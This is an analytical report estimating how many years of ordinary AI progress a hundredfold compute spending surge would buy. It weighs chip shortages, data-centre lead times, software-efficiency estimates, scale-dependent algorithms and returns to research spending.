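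The growth rate for newly sold chips fits questions about a whole country or industry. A government that acquired a hundred times as much computing power for every purpose, including research and running finished models, would be about five years ahead of ordinary growth in chip sales. The amount of useful work AI can do is growing faster, though. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, a hundredfold increase equals only three years of growth.

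Improvements in performance per dollar determine how long someone with an unchanged budget would have to wait to afford the same training run. A university or a small country might take more than a decade to catch up with a hundredfold spending surge, even if the leading companies caught up in three years.

### If the trend slows down

All these figures use past growth, which is correct for measuring how unusual a jump is, but the time rivals need to catch up depends on growth after the surge. If a government completes a hundredfold surge and ordinary training compute then grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, rivals would need five years to reach the same level rather than 2.9.

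There are good reasons to expect slower growth. Training compute has risen partly because training runs have grown longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI. If developers stopped lengthening them and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a hundredfold jump would equal about 3.6 years of growth at that rate.

Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, but their growth has since slowed to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, although it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

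In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. When the analysis appeared, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would push the date to about 2035. A surge that gave OpenAI a trillion-dollar cluster immediately would therefore have put it about five years ahead of the simple trend, or ten years ahead of the delayed one. So far, OpenAI's compute spending has not slowed in this way and is still growing about threefold a year.

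A slower trend helps a project only if the project can avoid the cause of the slowdown. A chip shortage, for example, would hold back a government as well as its rivals, unless the government took its rivals' chips.

### Chips and their prices

A spending surge can buy more compute only if chips are for sale. In May 2026 they were already scarce, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and its chief executive said in late 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and customers have booked TSMC's most advanced production line through 2028.

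Buyers can sometimes get around a shortage by outbidding other industries. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's output of advanced processor dies, the parts of a chip that do the arithmetic, so AI companies could take production from smartphone makers. But the same four designers used over 90% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and over 90% of the packaging capacity that joins the parts together, which left almost no other buyers to outbid. By 2026, processor production had become tight too.

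Prices have risen accordingly, even without a government crash programme. The rent for an H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, rose by around 30% in a few months, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* (spring 2026). Some kinds of computer memory rose by more than 600% in 2025. In October the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21%, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026).

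The effect of a surge on prices depends on its size relative to the whole market. In the worst case, the supply of chips cannot grow and other buyers keep spending the same amount. The industry invests about $1 trillion a year, so an extra $256 billion would raise prices by about a quarter and buy a fifth of the world's new chips. The higher prices would reduce the compute the surge buys by 0.1 OOM, or about seven weeks of trend growth. Other buyers would lose a fifth of their chips, which would also slow competing projects.

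If Anthropic instead raised its whole compute spending a hundredfold, from $40 billion a year to $4 trillion, under the same conditions, total spending and chip prices would both rise about fivefold. Anthropic's share of the new chips would go from 4% to about 80%, so it would get twenty times the compute. That would put it 1.9 years ahead of the trend, compared with 2.9 years if its compute had also risen a hundredfold.

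In practice, memory and chip makers sell much of their output in advance under long contracts, and CNAS notes that extra capacity is then "unavailable at any price". A government, unlike a company, could break such contracts by law, but it would have less power over factories abroad. Berg and Ho also warn that a national project might begin during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia could lose much of its supply.

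### Buildings and lead times

A developer that has the chips still needs somewhere to run them. Epoch AI puts the typical time to build a gigawatt data centre at 2.1 years. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI tracks, with xAI's projection of 12 months for Colossus 2 at the fast end. Epoch AI measures from when its researchers see land clearing or construction in satellite images or find it in permits. This leaves out earlier work such as choosing a site and securing a power supply, so a project that starts with only money would need longer.

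Different kinds of expansion have very different lead times. The next table shows the value of a hundredfold jump in compute minus Epoch AI's estimate of the lead time at each scale of investment. The results don't account for the time spent on the training run itself, which would subtract another 0.3 years if the run lasted 100 days.

| What the surge has to do | Scale of investment | Lead time | Lead at 5× a year | Lead at 2.5× a year |
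|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years | 2.4 years | 4.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years | 0.9 to 1.9 years | 3.0 to 4.0 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years | −0.1 to 0.9 years | 2.0 to 3.0 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years | −2.1 to −1.1 years | 0 to 1.0 years |

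A negative lead means the ordinary trend would reach the same level before the surge finished. This can't happen if the trend needs the same factories as the surge. Training compute then couldn't keep growing fivefold a year, and the column for 2.5-fold growth would be more accurate.

Small surges can therefore get ahead of the trend more easily than large ones. In 2020 a developer could have spent a hundred times the cost of a typical training run and still have rented or bought all the chips within months. A hundredfold surge today needs construction that takes years, and the lead shrinks during that time. A project that takes over finished data centres is the clearest exception, because it can skip most of the wait.

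Political will can shorten some of these times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a data centre of that size normally took one to two years. Berg and Ho point out that the US government used a top-priority rating to get supplies for the Manhattan Project ahead of other users. Saving a year of construction adds a year to the lead, the same as making the training run five times as large.

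### Trial runs, data and the length of the run

In an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that small trials have to come first because a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithms before it commits money to a large run. Grok 4 may be an example of scaling up without the right algorithms. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some people suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

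Trials use little compute, but they take time, and some have to run one after another. Two intermediate runs of 100 days each would delay the final run by more than half a year. The project could do much of this work while it waited for its data centres, so the trials would reduce the lead mainly if the chips were ready before the trials were finished, as they would be if a government seized existing chips.

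A larger run also needs more training data. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimated that the data available by 2030 would support runs of between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The national project's run falls near the bottom of that range, but it would take place before 2030. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts a shortage at a tenth of that run's size, with the 2028 models having 4.5 times less data than they should. Compute used on repeated or poorer data still counts as training compute, but the model may learn less from it.

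Finally, a project short of chips could train for longer. This works only up to a point, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms and may finish with a better model on the same date. If waiting a year multiplies the value of each day of training by g, the longest useful run is:

longest run in years = 1 / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so g is about 4.05. The longest useful run is therefore 1/ln(4.05), or about 0.72 years (8.6 months). Allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates, the range is 6 to 14 months. Leading developers were on course to reach this limit around 2027.

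Extending a run from 100 days to 8.6 months multiplies its compute by 2.6, which equals 0.6 years of trend at fivefold growth per year. But the extra training takes about 0.44 years, so the project's lead over the trend grows by only about two months. At that growth rate, the lead is greatest with a run of about seven and a half months and shrinks with longer runs.

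## Counting better algorithms along with more compute

Growth in training compute is only part of the ordinary trend in AI. Developers also find better algorithms and training data, so each year they need less compute to reach a given capability. Software progress is this yearly fall in required compute. If developers can match last year's best model with a tenth of the compute it took, software progress is tenfold, or one order of magnitude (OOM), a year.

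In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the study of the national project, explains how researchers combine the two trends in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × gain in software efficiency since a reference date

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference date. The run has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP, because a developer with the old methods would need that much compute to get the same result.

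Compute and software efficiency multiply, so their logarithms add, and the formula for a surge becomes:

years of trend = log10(multiplier) / (compute growth + software growth)

Both growth rates are in OOM a year.

### Why faster software progress makes a surge worth fewer years

If compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency tenfold, an ordinary year multiplies effective compute by 50, or 1.7 OOMs. A hundredfold surge in compute adds two OOMs, so it equals only 1.2 years of ordinary progress. The table shows the result for other rates of software progress, with compute still growing fivefold a year.

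| Software progress a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Years of trend in a hundredfold surge | Years of trend in a ten-thousandfold surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The surge amounts to fewer years of progress when better algorithms are counted, because they make chips more useful for everyone, including developers who took no part in the surge. The hundredfold surge adds the same two OOMs in every row, while an ordinary year adds more from one row to the next. The number of years measures how soon the trend would catch up, not how much better the surge's model would be in the meantime.

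If software improves tenfold a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress at the trend rate would need about 10^17 times the compute, compared with about 10 million times if software stood still. Software progress also makes the answer less sensitive to a slowdown in chips. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the progress from a hundredfold surge would rise from 2.9 to 5.0 years' worth without software progress, but only from 1.2 to 1.4 years' worth with tenfold software progress.

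A rough estimate from a forum comment falls within the table's range. Shortly before publishing *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that two years of overall AI progress were perhaps equal to a 400-fold increase in effective compute. That is twentyfold a year, which would mean fourfold software progress on top of fivefold compute growth. At that rate, a hundredfold surge is worth about 1.5 years. Greenblatt added that such a figure might not mean much, because current approaches may have limits that more compute can't remove.

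Subtracting the calendar time now takes more care. A project can adopt new algorithms while it builds its data centres, so only its compute has to outrun the trend:

lead over trend = (log10(multiplier) − calendar years × compute growth) / (compute growth + software growth)

A hundredfold jump in compute that takes two years ends with four times as much compute as the trend, since ordinary growth would have multiplied compute by 25 in that time. That is a lead of about ten months without software progress, six months with threefold software progress, and about four months with tenfold. The national project's 500-fold run, which was 1.4 years ahead on compute alone, would be 0.8 years ahead with threefold software progress and 0.6 with tenfold.

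These leads depend on the project having methods as good as anyone's. A secret project that froze its algorithms at the start might fall behind. If the project took two years and software efficiency elsewhere grew tenfold a year, it would finish about 0.8 years behind the trend, despite having four times the compute.

### How fast software improves

Researchers estimate software progress in two main ways. Some choose a test score, find the least compute any model has used to reach it, and measure how fast that minimum falls. Others fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date.

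Ho and several colleagues used both in a 2024 study of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or by half every eight months. Their figure became the standard one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold. But Ho's figure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since gained a great deal from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason through problems and carry out tasks. By one estimate in Epoch AI's review, the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have.

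*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different benchmarks on a single capability scale. With compute held constant, better software raised capability by 0.297 units a year. With software held constant, a tenfold increase in compute raised it by about 0.387 units. A year of software progress was therefore equivalent to 0.297 / 0.387, or 0.77 OOM of compute, which is about a sixfold increase. The 0.387 figure comes from families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. Only three families were suitable, and across them the estimate of software progress ranged from none to fiftyfold a year.

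The highest widely cited estimates measure catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has reached it. In late 2025 Aaron Scher compared models released since 2023. He estimated 16-fold progress a year at the median score level, and nearly 60-fold using an average weighted by his own judgement. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports the higher figure as the top of its range.

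Averages like this can depend on very few models, and one of Scher's score levels implied progress of about 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Repeated every month, that fivefold gain would reach 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year, but xAI had probably just used its compute less efficiently. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

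Differences between developers also distort the statistical models that assume everyone has equally good software at any given time. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and separated the progress that all developers shared from each company's own advantage. Some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. Even within one company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Ho acknowledges Parker Whitfill's criticism that one of Ho's papers ignored such differences, and that the true rate of progress could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the paper found.

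Mertens and colleagues' data show 7.5-fold shared progress between the first and last periods they compared. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly rate is roughly 3.5-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. He gave the most weight to the compute needed to run a finished model, which may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train one.

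Ho's best guess, after allowing for post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day. The next table applies the formula to the central estimates.

| Estimate | What it covers | Software progress a year | Years of trend in a hundredfold surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running models | 2.5-fold | 1.8 |
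| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2023 to 2024 | 3.5-fold | 1.6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining, on one capability scale | 6-fold | 1.4 |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All of training | 10-fold | 1.2 |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1.1 to 0.8 |

Estimates of software progress differ by a factor of more than 20, but the value of the surge only falls from 1.8 years to 0.8, because the formula uses logarithms and also includes compute growth.

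Some errors would affect all of these estimates. Developers tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes software progress look faster than it is on other work. Adding the two growth rates can also count the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example in which a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold software gain, but an estimate of its compute that assumes constant utilisation already includes that gain.

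Mertens and colleagues also found that software mattered much less for the best models. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, and calculate that more compute could explain all of the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of their last. If that were generally true, a hundredfold surge would bring close to 2.9 years of progress. But compute rose almost 5,000-fold between those two models, far more than the general trend would produce in under two years. The comparison exaggerates how quickly the frontier moved, because GPT-4 came out in the same period as Llama 2 and had used far more compute.

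### How much of the progress is better data

A tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different.

Ho offers two explanations and thinks both matter, although he isn't sure they account for the whole gap. One is that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, and the other is that training data has become much better. Early developers trained on web pages with little filtering. Developers now select pages carefully, pay experts to write examples, and have existing models generate exercises for new ones. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of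 the larger model's capability with only 3% of its training compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested the idea directly, using one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. It trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching to the newer model recipe was worth only a 3.7-fold increase.

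Together the two changes improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, which would make a hundredfold surge worth 2.2 years. The researchers expect that they missed some progress, because some improvements work only in larger models and they left out expert-written and AI-generated data. But careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, since a large model has room to learn from text of mixed quality and may do better with more text than with cleaner text.

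Another check uses nanochat, a recent program for training small language models. Using it to train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how this 600-fold fall might divide: sixfold from cheaper hardware, eightfold from better data, fivefold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from engineering. The breakdown is a guess, but the hardware figure follows from a known trend in chip prices. Excluding hardware leaves a hundredfold software gain over seven years, or a little under twofold a year.

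If data is the main source of software progress, a spending surge may be able to buy some of that progress. Data companies such as Surge AI already earn over $1 billion a year, and AI developers spend billions on data. A project with a hundred times the budget could order far more expert-written examples than its rivals, so its effective compute might rise by more than its training compute.

Distillation works differently because somebody has to train the stronger model first, so it helps followers more than the leader. This is one reason catch-up rates are so high. It also makes them a poor measure of how fast the frontier would have moved, though they give a fair idea of how long a lead might last once rivals can learn from the new model. With a catch-up rate of 60-fold a year and their own compute growth on top, rivals would close a hundredfold gap in about ten months. A government that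 kept its model secret would deny them the outputs they needed for distillation.

### Improvements that grow with scale

Some algorithms save a much larger percentage of compute in large runs than in small ones, so they become more efficient as compute rises, even if nobody invents anything new. The formula so far leaves out this effect because it treats software and compute as separate.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains in the 2024 study, about 22,000-fold over the whole period. They started with a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and replaced its newer parts with older ones. A newer way of recording the order of words, for example, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. When they replaced four parts at once, the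 modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older version, although the four separate gains multiply to 3.43. Even after adding estimates from other studies, they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement.

They then compared two whole designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the Transformer. The LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, processes text one piece at a time, keeping a running summary. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, directly compares all the pieces of a passage with one another. The researchers trained both at a range of sizes, up to a few tens of millions of parameters, and measured the error in predicting text. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

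The advantage grows because the Transformer's error falls along a steeper curve:

1. With compute C, the Transformer's error above the lowest possible level is proportional to C^(−0.093).
2. An LSTM's error is proportional to D^(−0.067), where D is its own compute. To reach the same error, D has to grow in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39.
3. The Transformer's efficiency gain is D / C, so it grows in proportion to C^0.39.

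Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large.

A second scale-dependent improvement corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Until 2022 they followed a rule that made models too large for the amount of text, which wasted more compute as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to the largest training runs and found a total gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Scale-dependent changes accounted for 89% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

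The curves extend to about 10^23 FLOP, far beyond the experiments, which used at most about 10^18, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. In a revised analysis, the researchers put the total at 3,360-fold. Varying the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction gave totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Few people have tried to train large LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The finding that the Transformer gains more from scale is much firmer than any of these totals.

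The researchers also show that the measured rate depends on the method chosen for comparison. If developers kept training the same kind of modern Transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency would appear to rise 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

### What scale-dependence does to the surge

Scale-dependent improvements make a surge worth more years, because a project that suddenly multiplies its compute gets the extra efficiency at once. In the extreme case, all measured software progress comes from using known methods at larger scale. Suppose their efficiency grows in proportion to C^p:

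1. Effective compute is proportional to C × C^p, or C^(1+p).
2. If compute grows by g OOM in an ordinary year, effective compute grows by (1 + p) × g.
3. A surge that multiplies compute by M raises effective compute by (1 + p) × log10(M).
4. The surge is therefore worth (1 + p) × log10(M) / ((1 + p) × g) years. The factor (1 + p) cancels and leaves log10(M) / g.

This is the original formula, so a hundredfold surge is again worth 2.9 years, whatever the measured rate of software progress. If that rate were tenfold a year, for example, p would be 1.43, and a hundredfold increase in compute would raise effective compute about 73,000-fold. Effective compute would grow 50-fold in an ordinary year, so the same increase would normally take 2.9 years.

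In practice, developers both scale up old methods and find new ones. If s is the share of measured software growth that comes from scaling known methods, the formula becomes:

years of trend = (log10(multiplier) / compute growth) × (compute growth + s × software growth) / (compute growth + software growth)

| Share from scaling known methods | Software progress 3-fold a year | Software progress 10-fold a year | Software progress 50-fold a year |
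|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Half | 2.3 years | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 90% | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| All | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

Using the 89% from Gundlach and colleagues as s would overstate it, because their figure includes the whole benefit of the Transformer, some of which developers would have had even if compute had never grown. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates out that part using the same data. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency at the frontier rose 21,400-fold relative to an LSTM. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold. On a log scale, about half of the gain needed larger training runs, which would make a hundredfold surge worth around two years.

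The share could be higher today. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which happened only once. Gundlach and colleagues also assumed that mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, always doubles efficiency. Forethought cites two other studies that found gains of sevenfold and twentyfold, both rising with compute. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, probably also works better at scale, since a weak model rarely succeeds and has little to learn from, but nobody has measured that effect cleanly.

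There is also evidence that the share is lower. Ho points out that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Catch-up estimates also count against the extreme case. They track the least compute needed to reach a fixed score, and using old methods in larger runs can't lower that minimum. Even if the estimates are several times too high, developers must have found better methods or better data. Some improvements also shrink with scale. According to one study that Forethought cites, filtering the training data helps at low compute but does harm in large enough runs, so a surge would lose part of that gain.

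### How companies probably measure their own progress

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect of scale on AI companies' own estimates is probably small. He suspects they compare this year's methods with last year's, rather than with something as old as an LSTM. Compute grows only a few-fold between the two measurements, so a scale-dependent improvement has little time to become more valuable.

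Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and new methods. The company calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 shows that the new methods are about three times as efficient.

To remove the effect of scale, the company would test the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP. In Davidson's example, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, so the gain is 2.5-fold. Published estimates differ by much more than the gap between 2.5 and 3.

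The right figure is 2.5 for Davidson's question of how quickly software would improve if compute stopped growing, but threefold for a spending surge, because ordinary developers get larger training runs as well as new methods. In his example, one ordinary year took the company from 10^25 FLOP to the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP with 2025 methods. A hundredfold surge with the same methods would have reached 10^27 FLOP, or about two ordinary years of progress.

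The simple formula therefore works for a rate measured against last year's methods, but a rate measured against a much older design needs the correction for scale. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies come from comparisons with recent methods, though the companies don't publish these calculations. If he is right and the rumours are accurate, a hundredfold surge is worth 1.2 years of progress.

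A hundredfold surge could bring between 0.8 and 2.9 years of progress. The low end would require software to improve fiftyfold a year, and the high end would require developers to have found almost nothing new. Most of the evidence fits a figure between one and a little over two years. If the surge takes two years, the full range puts the project only three to ten months ahead of trend, provided it keeps up with everyone else's methods.

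Better measurements could narrow this uncertainty considerably. Ho would like to see experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues run at much larger scales, and figures for post-training, where public data is scarcest. Tadepalli considers the rate of efficiency progress the most valuable thing to measure for judging whether AI research could speed itself up.

Davidson asks AI companies to publish the comparison he describes, which requires testing last year's and this year's methods, each with last year's and this year's compute. A company already has two of the four results, from training last year's model and this year's. Testing the new methods with last year's compute would cost less than the latest training run. Testing the old methods with this year's compute could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and produce a model nobody would want to use, so companies would probably estimate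 that result from smaller runs.

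## When the money also speeds up research

The calculation so far assumes that a surge buys only a bigger training run, while software improves at its usual pace. A project with a hundred times the money would probably also spend some of it on research, which would bring better algorithms sooner. It could buy chips for more experiments, hire more researchers, or pay for AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to write the code and run the tests.

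### Returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Cumulative input means all the research done so far, including this year's. If r is 1, doubling the total doubles software efficiency. If r is 0.5, the total has to quadruple for the same gain. A surge in research then adds:

extra software progress in OOM = r × log10(cumulative input with the surge / cumulative input on trend)

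Suppose research input has long grown fivefold a year, and a project then runs it for one year at 100 times its current rate:

1. After steady fivefold growth, all past research adds up to 1/ln(5), or 0.62 years' worth of work at the current rate.
2. An ordinary year would multiply that total by five, to 3.1.
3. The surge year adds 100 instead, which makes the total 100.6, or about 160 times what it was.
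4. Dividing 160 by 5 gives 32, and log10(32) is 1.5. With r = 1 and no other limit, software ends the year 1.5 OOMs ahead of the trend.

Converting this to years requires the ordinary pace of progress, which also depends on r. If input grows fivefold a year and r is 1, software improves fivefold a year too. With training compute also growing fivefold, effective compute grows 25-fold, or 1.4 OOMs, a year. At that pace, the research surge is worth a lead of 1.1 years.

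| Returns to research effort (r) | Software progress in an ordinary year | Extra software progress from the surge | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2-fold | 0.8 OOM | 0.7 years |
| 0.7 | 3-fold | 1.1 OOM | 0.9 years |
| 1 | 5-fold | 1.5 OOM | 1.1 years |
| 1.4 | 9.5-fold | 2.1 OOM | 1.3 years |

A training run a hundred times larger, finished in the same year, would by itself give a lead of 0.9 years when r is 1. Adding the research surge raises the lead to 2.0 years, so leaving research out can understate the lead by about half.

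The research lead fades if the extra spending stops, because ordinary research soon far exceeds the research done in one exceptional year. If research input returns to its old path, the lead of 1.5 OOMs shrinks to 0.9 after one year, 0.35 after two and 0.1 after three.

### Why the real gain is smaller

Scaling up research a hundredfold costs far more than scaling up one training run a hundredfold, because research already uses much of a leading company's compute. An Apollo-sized budget is only about six times Anthropic's yearly compute bill. If r = 1, running research at six times its starting rate for a year adds 0.3 OOM, or a lead of about three months.

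Research also has to happen partly in sequence. The second experiment often depends on the result of the first, and a hundred teams working at once will duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model of research in which this loss has its own term:

rate of software improvement ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

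Here A is software efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra research helps when people do it all at the same time. Under steady growth, r equals λ/β. The effect of a sudden surge depends on λ as well as r. With r still equal to 1, the one-year hundredfold surge adds 1.5 OOMs if λ is 1, 1.2 OOMs if λ is 0.5, and 0.7 OOMs if λ is 0.25. Nobody has measured λ well for AI research, because nobody has tried a surge like this.

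Hiring researchers is harder than buying chips. An extended version of the model combines labour and compute, with exponents of about 0.67 and 0.33. These come from an earlier estimate for OpenAI, which also put r at about 0.95. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If a project multiplies its research compute by 100 while its staff grows at that normal rate, its research input initially rises only 4.6-fold. Over the year, it gets about 0.4 OOM ahead of the trend, or about four months of progress, even with λ at 1.

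Large tests can also take months, even when money is plentiful. This matters less if researchers can find the best ideas in small, quick experiments.

### Whether the largest advances needed large computers

A team at the University of Chicago's XLab sorted past algorithmic improvements in language models by whether they help at small scale. The team reviewed published models and ran tests on a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). For each algorithm, they asked how much extra compute a model without it would need to reach the same error in predicting text.

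Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold efficiency gain. One of them, layer normalization, already sped up the much smaller networks of 2016. The advances that needed a lot of compute brought gains of 10- to 50-fold or higher, and Josephson suggests that they account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Nearly all of these advances were the Transformer and its derivatives. Another was multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It looked unimpressive in 2019, when researchers tried it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, but became important as models grew.

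Despite being short of chips, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with a final run of 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But according to Josephson, DeepSeek-V3's most valuable innovations were also ones that work best at scale.

Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though frontier runs have become rarer. Josephson replied that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at a leading laboratory, which is a lot of compute by the standards of a few years ago. Both could be right, since mid-sized experiments may be enough to find an advance that small ones would miss.

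The 99% figure makes the evidence for the division look stronger than it is. The team ran its tests at one small scale, relied on the literature for larger ones, and left out post-training. One invention, the Transformer, also dominates the total. Still, if the pattern holds, money spent on large experiments would buy more progress than the same money spent on extra staff, and a project that could only run small experiments would find mostly small improvements.

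### Task length and compute

Whitfill and colleagues studied how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. They measured capability using time horizons from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months.

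The argument goes from compute to task length in four steps:

1. Task length depends on effective compute, the product of software efficiency and training compute.
2. Software efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute, multiplied by λ/β.
3. If experiments and training keep roughly the same shares of research and development (R&D) compute, both parts of effective compute grow in proportion to the total.
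4. Task length and total compute have each grown at a constant rate, so the ratio between the two growth rates must also be constant.

The resulting proposition is:

growth in task length = c × growth in total R&D compute

where c = γ × (1 + λ/β), and γ is the percentage rise in task length from a 1% rise in training compute. If compute growth halves, growth in task length halves too. Adding researchers to the model changes little: with staff growing as before, halving compute growth cuts growth in task length by about 45%.

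The researchers reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. On a logarithmic scale, the compute forms almost a straight line, with nearly the same slope as the time horizons of OpenAI's models. They then applied the ratio to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for month-long tasks is seven years. The delay is longer for longer tasks because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. These dates are more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as predictions, because OpenAI has since increased its planned spending.

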